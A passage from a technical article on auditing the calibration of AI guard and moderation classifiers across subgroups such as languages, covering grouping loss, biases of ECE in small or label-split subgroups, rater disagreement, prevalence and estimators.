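The inequality requires that each prompt belong to exactly one subgroup and that every ECE use the same bins. If an analyst gives a small subgroup wider bins because it has few prompts, errors at different scores can cancel within those bins, and the average of the subgroup ECEs can fall below the overall ECE.

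### When overall calibration does carry over

Overall calibration guarantees calibration in every subgroup defined by the prompts' text if all prompts with the same score have the same true probability. The rate in each subgroup is then an average of identical numbers, so it equals the score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that this is the condition for zero grouping loss. If the true probability instead varies among prompts with a score of 0.3, those with a true probability above 0.3 form a subgroup for which the score is too low. A guarantee for every possible subgroup is therefore equivalent to zero grouping loss, which nobody can check directly because the true probability is unknown.

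Checking a list of named subgroups is possible but gives a weaker result. Suppose 400 prompts have a score of 0.3, with 100 in each cell of this table, which shows the fraction that is harmful:

| | Chemistry | Other topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Swahili | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The average true probability is 0.3 for English, Swahili, chemistry and other topics. Audits by language or by topic alone therefore find no error, even though the score is off by 0.2 in every combination of language and topic. Multicalibration, which requires calibration in many overlapping subgroups at once, would exclude this case only if those subgroups included the combinations. Even then, the true probability could vary within a combination, for instance between chemistry homework and requests for synthesis routes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that guarantees for individual inputs are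 impossible in general, which is why much research focuses on subgroups instead.

### Why splitting by the true label doesn't test subgroups

Calculating one ECE for the harmful prompts and another for the benign ones doesn't show whether a classifier is calibrated. Among harmful prompts, the observed rate is 1 at every score, so the ECE is 1 minus their average score. Even a classifier that outputs the true probability would fail this test. If ten prompts each have a true probability of 0.3, all ten should score 0.3, including the three or so that turn out to be harmful.

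Suppose that in the example of 1,000 English and Swahili prompts, the scores of 0.2 and 0.7 are the true probabilities, so there is no grouping loss. The average score is 0.55 for the 400 harmful prompts and 0.30 for the 600 benign ones. The ECE is then 0.45 for harmful prompts and 0.30 for benign prompts, although no score is wrong. For any calibrated classifier, these two ECEs equal the Brier score divided by the share of harmful or benign prompts (here 0.18/0.4 and 0.18/0.6). They measure how well the classifier separates harmful from benign prompts, and at a given Brier score, the ECE for harmful prompts is higher when harm is rarer.

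In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) reports an ECE of this kind for detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads). One version of the detector Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 on all examples and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas concludes that the detector is badly miscalibrated on attacks. The test set had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so a detector that gave every document a score of 0.072 would have had an ECE of zero overall and 0.928 on the attacks. The 0.907 does mean that the detector gave most attacks very low scores, which is important, but this failure to recognise attacks can occur with or without miscalibration in a subgroup.

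Two of the seven prompt datasets that Liu and colleagues used, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so measuring calibration on them amounts to splitting by label. A model that is sure every prompt is harmful gets a near-perfect ECE on such a dataset because it is always right. One correction that Liu and colleagues tried pushed WildGuard's scores towards "harmful". It lowered the model's ECE on HarmBench from 6.3% to 0.1% but raised its ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is mostly benign, from 33.8% to 58.7%.

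Which model ranks first also depends on the two all-harmful datasets. WildGuard has the lowest average ECE for prompts across all seven datasets, at 14.4%. Across only the five mixed datasets, its average is 18.1%, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive has the lowest, at 15.5%.

Lek and colleagues also test the opposite case, a set of only harmless prompts. They took it from PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming wording such as "how to kill a mosquito", and kept only the items that annotators had marked as harmless. The smallest Granite Guardian model has an ECE of 65% on this set because it gives harmless prompts high scores. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE whether or not PHTest is included, but WildGuard's average is lower than Llama Guard 3's only when PHTest is excluded.

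A subgroup is suitable for a calibration test if an analyst can tell which prompts belong to it before anyone labels them. "Questions about killing something" is suitable, but "harmless questions about killing something" is not, because membership depends on the labels.

### What developers publish

In 2024, Liu and colleagues urged developers to publish calibration results with every new guard model. Many published results still measure decisions at a threshold. The usual figures are recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags), the false positive rate (the share of benign items that it flags), and F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful.

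Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page presents the Meta model's score as the probability of the "unsafe" class. For Llama Guard 4, the model card on NVIDIA's site lists 69% recall and an 11% false positive rate for judging English responses, compared with 43% and 3% for multilingual ones. Both rates would be lower for multilingual text if the model gave lower scores to non-English text, whether harmful or not. That would be a reason to check calibration by language, but a different mix of texts could produce the same pattern.

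*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces guard models for 17 languages and compares F1 on English and multilingual versions of several benchmarks. On one version of the XSafety benchmark, the main model has an F1 of 72 for English and 35 for the multilingual set. Scores that are too low on the multilingual set could cause this gap, but so could poorer ranking or a smaller share of harmful prompts in that set.

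OpenAI has described its moderation scores in different ways. Earlier documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned against interpreting the scores as probabilities. The forum announcement of the 2024 model, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, says the new scores are "designed to represent the probability" of a policy violation and that thresholds should work very similarly with future models. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide calls the scores the model's "confidence" and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration as the model changes.

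OpenAI's announcement and developer information give ranking results for the 2024 model but no calibration figure. Across the 40 languages tested, the biggest improvement over the previous model was 6.4-fold, for Telugu.

Some developers publish calibration results. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for the harmful probability of ResponseGuard, a guard model for text and images. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single constant, reduces it to 1.5%. Even with an ECE of zero, a subgroup making up a tenth of the prompts scored 0.2 could have any harmful rate from 0% to 100%.

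Lek and colleagues, who developed LLaDA-Guard, publish its average ECE, Brier score and log-loss alongside those of twelve other guard models, and they give the ECE for each dataset. LLaDA-Guard's ECE averages 8.75% but ranges from 1.9% on one dataset to 16.0% on another. Because they average the ECEs of separate datasets instead of pooling all examples, errors in one dataset can't cancel errors in another. But they don't break the results down by language, so errors in different languages can still cancel within a dataset.

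## Choosing the labels, prompts and subgroups for an audit

An auditor compares the classifier's scores with observed misuse rates inside each subgroup to find errors that cancel out in the overall figure. The result depends heavily on how the auditor labels, samples and groups the prompts. Poor choices can hide a real gap between scores and rates or produce a false one.

### Whose policy defines harm

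The true probability Q depends on the policy behind the label. If a benchmark's policy forbids requests that an operator allows, a classifier that follows the operator's policy will look miscalibrated on those requests. The same prompts and classifier outputs can give different results under two policies. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o label the XSafety prompts twice, once with Llama Guard 3's instructions and once with those of Aegis, another guard model. On the English prompts, the F1 of Google's Perspective API was 28 with the first set of labels and 34 with the second.

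The label must also describe the prompt alone. BeaverTails, one of the seven benchmarks that Hu combined, labels each prompt together with its response. A harmful request followed by a refusal can therefore count as safe, which would make an accurate prompt classifier look too strict.

Hu checked the labels of six of these benchmarks by having two language models, gpt-5.5 and claude-opus-4-8, relabel 25 items from each. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the benchmark labels was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis's own benchmark, where they agreed with each other at 0.91. If half of the 25 Aegis items were harmful, each model would have disputed about four or five labels. The sample is small, and the two models may share mistakes. But if about a sixth of the labels are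 wrong, those errors could easily produce a calibration error of a few points on that benchmark.

### Disagreement between raters

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between raters. Raters may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging a whole exchange when they should judge only the response. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on offensive language leaves unclear whether it covers quoting such language in a lesson. Or raters may have different values. A majority vote mixes these causes together, even though mistakes call for better training and quality control, ambiguity calls for a clearer policy, and a conflict of values calls for a decision about whose views should count.

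An auditor should try to remove mistakes, since they don't belong in Q. The other disagreements would remain even if every rater did the task correctly, so the auditor has to decide whether the score should predict one random rater's label or the majority label of several. If 30% of raters would call a prompt harmful, a majority of three will do so only about 22% of the time. An audit that used three raters for English prompts and one for Bengali prompts could therefore find grouping loss between the two sets even if they were equally harmful.

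*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, cites an argument that ECE is unsound when annotators disagree, because the majority label is then not a valid reference. This seems too strong if the operator's policy is to follow the majority, since the score should then predict the majority label. The argument is fair if people read the score as the share of raters who would object.

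Labellers often disagree about prompts in the middle of the score range. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students label 1,275 prompts that a group of classifiers had scored between 0.35 and 0.65. Where several students labelled the same prompt, their kappa was 0.55. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72.5% of the prompts. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 15.2% and from harmful to safe for 12.3%, so the share labelled harmful rose by 2.9 percentage points, which would barely change an overall calibration figure.

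The students changed the label from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts, which often disguise their purpose, but for only 7.0% of the others. Training a classifier on the new labels instead of the original ones raised its F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, which is some evidence that the new labels are better.

In this study, Ferrao and colleagues gave each student a different 0.05-wide band of scores. In a calibration audit, a strict student would raise the observed rate in one band and make the classifier appear miscalibrated there. Auditors can avoid this by assigning raters to prompts at random.

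### Labels that are less accurate in one language

Random assignment isn't possible across languages, because few raters read all of them. Suppose that raters in one language miss a share a of the harmful prompts and wrongly mark a share b of the benign ones as harmful. If the real rate of harm at some score is r, the audit will measure

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r(1-a) + (1-r)\,b$$

Suppose a classifier gives a set of Swahili prompts a score of 0.6, and raters miss a quarter of the harmful ones but make no other mistakes. If the true share of harmful prompts is 0.6, the audit measures 0.45 and reports a gap that doesn't exist. If the true share is 0.8, the audit measures 0.6 and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated.

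At low scores, even accurate raters can distort the measured rate of harmful prompts. If 1% of the prompts at a score are harmful and raters mark 1% of the benign ones as harmful, the measured rate is about 2%, twice the true rate.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, flipped up to 30% of test labels at random and measured calibration again without changing the model. In every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. On one income dataset, flipping 10% of the labels changed the error by at least 20%. The flips were equally likely in every group, so the experiment doesn't cover the harder case in which raters make more mistakes in one language.

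Kumar and colleagues avoided labelling each language separately by reusing the English labels for translations into 16 languages. This works only if translation preserves the harm, and they warn that translation errors can change it. To check, they had three raters per text judge both the English original and its translation, for 50 texts in each language. Agreement between the two versions' majority labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on a scale similar to kappa's), was 0.76 for Japanese and at least 0.91 for every other language. Raters agreed with each other far less, with alphas on the translated texts ranging from 0.33 for Dutch to 0.48 for Czech.

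Even when an audit uses untranslated prompts, it helps to have the raters for every language also label a shared set of English prompts. If the Japanese-speaking raters are stricter than the others on the shared set, some of the apparent gap for Japanese probably comes from their strictness.

### Prevalence

Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic. Hu balances harmful and benign items so that a model can't look good by flagging everything. This is sensible for comparing models, but a score calibrated on such a set will be far too high for ordinary traffic.

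Suppose that traffic contains the same kinds of harmful prompts and the same kinds of benign prompts as the benchmark, only in different proportions. Write π for the prevalence in traffic and π₀ for the prevalence in the benchmark. By Bayes' rule, a score s that is calibrated on the benchmark corresponds to a real rate r in traffic, where

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

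With a half-harmful benchmark and a prevalence of 1% in traffic, the last factor is 1/99.

| Score, calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark | Real rate if 1% of traffic is harmful | Real rate if 10% of traffic is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 92% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to subgroups. Suppose half of all traffic is coding questions, 1% of them harmful, and half is weapons questions, 10% of them harmful. The classifier separates harmful from benign prompts equally well in both. Recalibrating on all traffic together would turn a score of 0.9 into 0.34, which is correct on average. But among prompts with that score, 8% of the coding questions and 50% of the weapons questions would be harmful. A classifier that took the topic fully into account could be calibrated for both groups despite their different prevalence.

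Prevalence can also change which model looks best. Hu finds that OLMo-2-7B, despite its many misses, is the best choice when at most 5% of items are harmful and a miss counts as much as a false alarm.

Bayes' rule can't correct for differences in the kind of prompt. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. Curated prompts can be even less representative. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) used a curated set called Dolly to choose thresholds that should flag 5% of benign prompts. Real users' prompts tended to score higher, so the thresholds flagged too many of them. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts came closer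 to the intended rate on another, but didn't match it exactly.

The best source of audit prompts is therefore the operator's own traffic. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about ten harmful ones, so an auditor may want to label extra prompts with high scores. Choosing prompts by score and subgroup doesn't change the rate of harm among prompts that share both, although choosing them by label does. To calculate an overall figure, the auditor weights each combination of score and subgroup by its share of traffic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses similar weights for a different purpose, multiplying a model's failure rate in each harm category by how common that category is in WildChat.

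### Test sets with only harmful prompts

Some benchmarks contain only harmful examples. On these, as in the harmful group of any split by label, the ECE for the probability of harm measures only how far the scores fall short of 1.

The ECE for confidence, which Liu and colleagues report, is harder to interpret. On an all-harmful set, accuracy equals recall, so this ECE compares confidence with recall. Suppose a model gives 90% of the prompts a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.1. Its confidence in its predicted label is always 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE for confidence is zero, even though its ECE for the probability of harm is 0.18.

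The original Llama Guard's ECE of 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts, the worst result for prompts in Liu and colleagues' comparison, mostly measures the harmful requests it missed. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was 68 percentage points above its recall, so it caught at most 32% of the harmful requests. In contrast, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest ECE on harmful items (0.030) of the six general-purpose models Hu tested, but it also flagged 85% of the benign items.

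An all-harmful set can still show whether harmful prompts score lower in one language than in another. It can also be combined with the scores of benign prompts from traffic and an estimate of the prevalence of harmful prompts to calculate the rate of harm at each score using Bayes' rule, provided that the set's harmful prompts resemble the ones users send.

### Which subgroups to check

Language and domain are obvious ways to group prompts. Prompts can also be grouped by the type of request (such as a factual question or a piece of fiction), the style of attack (such as role play), and whether they mention an identity such as a religion or a disability.

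Harm categories often don't cover a whole domain. For example, BeaverTails assigns categories only to harmful items, so a "weapons" subgroup built from its categories would leave out every harmless question about weapons.

The operator can correct a subgroup's scores only if it can tell which prompts belong to that subgroup when the classifier runs. Software can identify the language of most prompts, but attackers try to disguise the style of an attack. An audit can still reveal a problem in a subgroup that only human annotators can recognise, but correcting the scores would require training another model to recognise it. The audit should then use that model's group assignments, including its mistakes.

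Some prompts don't fit into one subgroup. Kumar and colleagues tested guard models on harmful requests that mix several languages. MD-Judge's F1 fell from 91 on the English versions to 50 on the mixed ones, while the F1 of their own main model fell from 94 to 89. Sorting such prompts by their most common language would spread these errors over several subgroups, so mixed-language prompts are better placed in their own subgroup.

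Groups fixed in advance are easy to interpret, but they only reveal problems that somebody thought to look for. An algorithm can instead search for regions of similar prompts where the observed rate differs from the score, but it will find differences even where there are none. Suppose every prompt with a score of 0.3 has a true probability of 0.3, and a search compares 100 groups of 100 such prompts each. The highest observed rate will typically be about 0.42 by chance alone. Auditors usually guard against this by searching in one half of the data and measuring the gap between rate and score in the other half. Even a gap that appears in both halves may be hard to act on if nobody can say what the prompts in that region have in common.

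### Translated prompts

Many languages have little labelled traffic, so researchers often translate English prompts. This gives every language the same items, but the results can depend on the translator. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 language models that output a probability for each possible answer. The models answered the same questions in English, in an existing human translation and in a new translation by a language model. The questions came from XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Belebele, which tests reading comprehension.

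| Benchmark | English accuracy | Human translation | Language-model translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |

Accuracy was higher on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The accuracy gap with English shrank from 10.0 to 4.1 points on XNLI, and from 15.3 to 6.2 points for Tamil on Belebele. Overconfidence also fell in most cases, for example from 8.2 to 2.4 points for Vietnamese on XNLI. A classifier tested only on machine-translated prompts could therefore look nearly as reliable in Tamil as in English and still do much worse on what Tamil speakers write.

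Du and colleagues think the likely reason is that language models stay close to the English wording, which makes the text easier for other models. Mistakes in the human translations could also explain part of the difference. The experiment used one translator and 100 items per combination, and neither benchmark is about safety.

The evidence from safety tasks is suggestive but less controlled. On PolyGuardPrompts, Kumar and colleagues' test set, accuracy was 4.4 to 7.5 points lower than in English for eight languages that came with the dataset. Du and colleagues translated the test set into five more languages, and in four of them the drop was only 0.9 to 1.9 points. GPT-4o had produced the original translations, so this doesn't compare human with machine translation, and the two sets of languages are different.

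Prompts that speakers wrote themselves avoid the translation problem, but people ask about different things in different languages. A gap between Tamil and English traffic might therefore come from the topics rather than the language. Careful human translations of the same prompts can help separate the two.

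## Estimating grouping loss from a finite sample

An audit has to estimate the rate of harm in each subgroup from a limited number of labels. Even if two languages have exactly the same rate at a given score, their rates in a sample will differ slightly. These differences add to the measured variance between subgroups, so sampling error alone can look like grouping loss. In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues published an estimator that subtracts this error. It needs only one label per example and groups similar inputs automatically instead of relying on predefined subgroups.

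### The estimator step by step

Applied to prompts, the procedure is:

1. Sort the labelled prompts into bins by score, for example 15 bins of equal width.
2. Split the prompts into two halves with the same mix of scores.
3. In each bin, use the first half to fit a decision tree that divides the prompts into regions.
4. In the second half, measure the fraction of harmful prompts in each region and in the bin as a whole.
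5. Calculate the variance between the regions' rates and subtract the part that sampling error would produce.
6. Average the results over all bins, weighted by their number of prompts, and subtract the part that comes from using bins at all.

A decision tree divides inputs using a series of yes/no questions, chosen to best separate harmful from benign examples. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used questions about the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, where inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together. An auditor who sees only a commercial classifier's scores could use the numbers from another language model instead. The second half of the data is necessary because the tree will also pick up differences that exist only by chance in the first half.

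As with named subgroups, the result is a lower bound because it leaves out variation within regions. A badly chosen tree lowers the bound but doesn't create grouping loss where there is none. This guarantee applies only to the exact variance between regions. An estimate from a small sample can still exceed the true grouping loss by chance.

Using more regions captures more of the variation but leaves fewer prompts in each. In simulations where they knew the true grouping loss, Perez-Lebel and colleagues got a bound close to it when the regions were small enough. They suggest about a dozen examples per region, although they used 30 in their tests on real models. The formula divides by the number of prompts in the region minus one, so it is undefined for a region with a single prompt.

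### Subtracting the sampling error

Take a bin with n prompts, of which $n_j$ are in region j. Write $\hat r_j$ for the measured rate of harm in the region and $\hat c$ for the measured rate in the whole bin. For a harmful/benign label, the corrected estimate for the bin is

$$\underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\hat r_j-\hat c)^2}_{\text{raw variance}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\hat r_j(1-\hat r_j)}{n_j-1} \;-\; \frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n-1}\right)}_{\text{sampling bias}}$$

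The sum in the brackets estimates the average squared sampling error of the regions' rates. The last term reduces the correction because part of that error shifts all the rates together, which doesn't increase the differences between them.

Suppose a bin has two regions of 20 prompts each, with 14 harmful prompts in one and 10 in the other. The harmful-prompt rates are 0.7 and 0.5, and the rate for the whole bin is 0.6.

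$$\text{raw variance} = \tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0100$$

$$\text{sampling bias} = \tfrac12\times\frac{0.21}{19}+\tfrac12\times\frac{0.25}{19}-\frac{0.24}{39} = 0.0121-0.0062 = 0.0060$$

The corrected estimate is about 0.0040, so more than half of the raw figure was probably noise. With 200 prompts per region and the same rates, the bias would be only 0.0006 and the corrected estimate would be 0.0094.

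The corrected estimate can be negative. If both regions had 12 harmful prompts out of 20, the raw variance would be zero and the corrected estimate −0.0065. A true variance can't be negative, but rounding negative estimates up to zero would make the average over many bins too high. A negative total means the sample contains no sign of grouping loss.

The same formula works when the regions are named subgroups, such as languages. The auditor then doesn't need a tree and can use all the labels to measure rates. If the 1,000 English and Swahili prompts from the earlier example had been a real sample, the correction would lower the explained grouping loss from 0.0138 to about 0.0134.

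### Subtracting the effect of the bins

A bin from 0.6 to 0.7 contains prompts with different scores. A tree might separate the prompts scored close to 0.6 from those scored close to 0.7, and if the classifier is calibrated, the two groups have different rates of harm. That difference is not grouping loss, because the prompts had different scores.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues remove this effect by fitting a smooth curve for the observed rate at each score and subtracting the curve's variance within each bin. They prove that for a calibrated classifier and N bins of equal width, the effect is at most 1/(4N²), which is 0.0025 for 10 bins and 0.0011 for 15. If the scores are spread evenly within the bins, the effect is a third of that bound. It can be much larger if the classifier's observed rate changes steeply within a bin.

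Wide bins also let errors at different scores cancel, so an audit with few bins can underestimate calibration loss and overestimate grouping loss.

### The grouping diagram

A grouping diagram is a reliability diagram that shows, for each bin, the observed rate in each region as well as the overall rate. It usually has just two regions so that the plot stays readable. The further apart the regions' points are, the greater the grouping loss. A classifier with a perfect reliability diagram can have one row of points well above the diagonal and another well below it.

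Perez-Lebel and colleagues add a 95% confidence interval to each region's point and grey out the point if the interval includes the whole bin's rate. In the example with 20 prompts per region, the intervals are roughly 0.46 to 0.88 and 0.27 to 0.73. Both include 0.6, so both points would be grey. With 200 prompts per region, the intervals narrow to about 0.63 to 0.76 and 0.43 to 0.57, which exclude 0.6, so neither point would be grey.

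### What the estimator found in image and text models

Perez-Lebel and colleagues first applied the estimator to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. The score was the classifier's confidence in its answer, and the label recorded whether the answer was right.

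Most of the models had substantial grouping loss, with estimates ranging from 0.003 for AlexNet to 0.036 for ConvNeXt Tiny. The square root of 0.036 is 0.19, so the typical gap between ConvNeXt's observed rate at a score and the true probability was at least 19 percentage points. Recalibration reduced ConvNeXt's calibration loss from 0.017 to zero, but its estimated grouping loss was still 0.039 afterwards. ViT B-16 was about as accurate (30% compared with 29%) but had an estimate of only 0.019, so accuracy is a poor guide to grouping loss.

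Correcting for sampling error matters here because, with 30 images per region, chance alone can raise the raw variance by as much as about 0.008. That is more than the corrected estimate for six of the 15 models.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no sign of grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs that the models had not been trained on. No estimate was above 0.003, and many were slightly negative. They also used ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs with added corruptions such as blur or artificial snow. For ResNet-152, the estimate was 0.020 when every image had snow but 0.002 when the images had a random mix of 19 corruptions. The researchers suspect that errors from different corruptions cancelled out. If so, an audit that pools many styles of attack could miss a problem that would be obvious within a single style.

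Their text experiment is closer to misuse classification. They gave BART, a language model, a question from Yahoo Answers and a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics". The model's score was its estimated probability that the statement was true. It had been trained on five topics, and they tested it separately on those five and on five new ones.

| Topics | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Calibration loss after recalibration | Estimated grouping loss |
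| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Not seen in training | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.015 |

On the new topics, recalibration again removed the calibration loss and left the grouping loss unchanged. These are old models and none of them screens prompts for misuse, so we can infer little about current guard models from the size of the estimates. But the experiments suggest looking first at languages, topics and styles of attack that were rare in the classifier's training data.

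*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the method to language models' confidence in their own answers and reports substantial grouping loss, both in subgroups defined by people and in subgroups found by a decision tree. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) also uses the method, correcting a classifier's scores with the rates measured in the regions.

### Using two labels per prompt

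A lower bound can show that a classifier has grouping loss but not that it has none. BART's estimate of zero on familiar topics could mean that BART has no grouping loss there or that the tree failed to detect it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues say that identifying models without grouping loss would require an upper bound. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes such a bound as difficult to obtain and proposes training models on pairs of labels for the same input.

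Pairs of labels also help with an audit. Suppose two raters judge each prompt independently, and Q is the probability that a single rater would call it harmful. Both will call it harmful with probability Q², so for the prompts at a given score,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S=s) = P(\text{both raters say harmful} \mid S=s) - C(s)^2$$

If 1,000 prompts with a score and observed rate of 0.3 each have a true probability of 0.3, both raters will flag about 90 of them, and the grouping loss at that score is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. If instead 300 of the prompts are certainly harmful and the rest certainly benign, both raters will flag those 300, and the grouping loss is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. Subtracting the square of the observed rate from the fraction of prompts that both raters flag estimates the whole grouping loss, not just a lower bound, and doesn't require any subgroups.

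The two raters must be independent. If they both misread the same slang or follow the same mistaken instruction, they will agree too often and the estimate will be too high. An operator whose labels are majority votes of three raters would need two separate panels of three for each prompt. The estimate also doesn't show which prompts have the wrong scores, so an auditor still needs subgroups to find them.

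### Why small subgroups have a higher ECE

Most audits compare the ECE of different subgroups instead of estimating grouping loss. This comparison tends to make the classifier look worse calibrated on small subgroups than it is. The ECE adds up the absolute gaps between predicted and measured rates, so chance errors in different bins don't cancel out. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will therefore have an ECE above zero in any real sample, and its ECE will tend to be higher in smaller samples.

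Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding", because taking absolute values folds the negative errors over onto the positive side. If a bin is perfectly calibrated and its measured rate has a standard error of σ, the average absolute gap is about 0.8σ. For n prompts with a score of s, that is

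$$\text{expected gap} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Suppose a score of 0.3 is exactly right for both Bengali and English prompts. The expected gap is still 0.052 with 50 Bengali prompts at that score and 0.005 with 5,000 English ones. The next table shows the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier when a subgroup's prompts are spread evenly over ten bins.

| Prompts in the subgroup | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier |
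| --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 |

With 200 Bengali and 20,000 English prompts, a classifier that is perfectly calibrated in both languages would be expected to show an ECE of 0.07 for Bengali and 0.007 for English from sampling error alone. An auditor who found these values might wrongly conclude that the classifier's calibration is ten times worse in Bengali.

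Sadatsafavi and colleagues show the same effect with real data. They fitted a model that predicts the risk of death after a heart attack and measured its calibration on random samples of the same patients, using a smoothed version of the ECE. The model stayed the same, but its average error was 0.0130 with 500 patients, 0.0071 with 2,000 and 0.0044 with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have had an average error of about 0.0120 with 500 patients.

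In a study of skin lesions, this bias produced a difference between groups that probably wasn't real. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained a model to recognise malignant lesions in a dataset with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Several calibration measures, calculated in the usual way, were worse for dark skin. The differences disappeared when the researchers cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one. Because a smaller test set also makes real differences harder to detect, they repeated the experiment with artificial data from a perfectly calibrated model. The ECE again rose as the sample shrank. Sample size can therefore explain the original gap, though the model may still have been less well calibrated for one group than the other. *On (assessing) the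 fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that the uncertainty for small groups is often too large to conclude anything about fairness.

The bias is worst when the true error is small. In an illustration by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, a true gap of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, while a gap of 0.045 elsewhere on the same curve appears as 0.047. A very high ECE in a small subgroup is therefore still a warning, but moderate values are misleading. Ricci Lara and colleagues add that recalibrating a model makes the problem more noticeable, because it removes much of the real error and leaves the sampling error.

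A simple check is to simulate the subgroup's ECE as if its scores were right. The auditor keeps the scores, draws a random label for each prompt with its score as the probability of harm, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs to expect from chance alone. The measured ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is above most of that range.

One can also correct the ECE itself. The method that did best in most of the tests by Sadatsafavi and colleagues shrinks all the measured gaps by the same factor, chosen so that the reduced gaps plus sampling error would produce the observed average. In the heart attack example, this lowered the ECE with 500 patients from 0.0130 to 0.0067, much closer to the 0.0039 that the method gave with 32,000 patients but still too high. When a model was clearly miscalibrated, the method sometimes corrected too much.

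### Testing many subgroups at once

An audit of 20 languages with ten score bins each makes 200 comparisons. An auditor who flags every gap that is significant at the 5% level will raise about ten false alarms even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated everywhere. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. A gap must then be about 3.7 standard errors from zero to be flagged, instead of about 2.

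The toolbox *meval* (2025) uses a refinement, Holm–Bonferroni, which applies that strict limit to the most significant result and slightly looser limits to the following ones. It compares subgroups with permutation tests, which shuffle the subgroup labels many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. The shuffled groups keep their original sizes, so the test accounts for the higher ECE of small groups. *meval* also warns against choosing which subgroups to test after looking at the results, because no correction can account for comparisons that the auditor made by eye and didn't count.

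Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, summarize miscalibration across all subgroups in one number. For each subgroup, they sort the examples by score and keep a running total of label minus score. The difference between the highest and lowest points of this total, divided by the number of examples, measures miscalibration without binning the scores. They then divide this measure by the subgroup's standard error so that small subgroups don't stand out just because they are noisy. Without this step, they found that the metric is mostly noise. The final metric is the largest result across subgroups, rescaled by the standard error of the full dataset.

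In the English and Swahili example, the miscalibration measured this way is 0.056 for English and 0.225 for Swahili, with standard errors of 0.015 and 0.030. The ratios of miscalibration to standard error are 3.8 and 7.4. For a calibrated classifier, this ratio would average at most about 1.6, so both languages look miscalibrated. The evidence is stronger for Swahili, even though it has only a quarter as many prompts.

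These methods need a list of subgroups. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, test instead whether any miscalibrated subgroup exists. The auditor first chooses a tolerance δ, such as 0.05, below which errors don't matter. Then one part of the data serves to train several models that predict the error (label minus score) from the features of each example. Write g(X) for a model's prediction. To look for scores that are too low, the test uses the rest of the data to calculate

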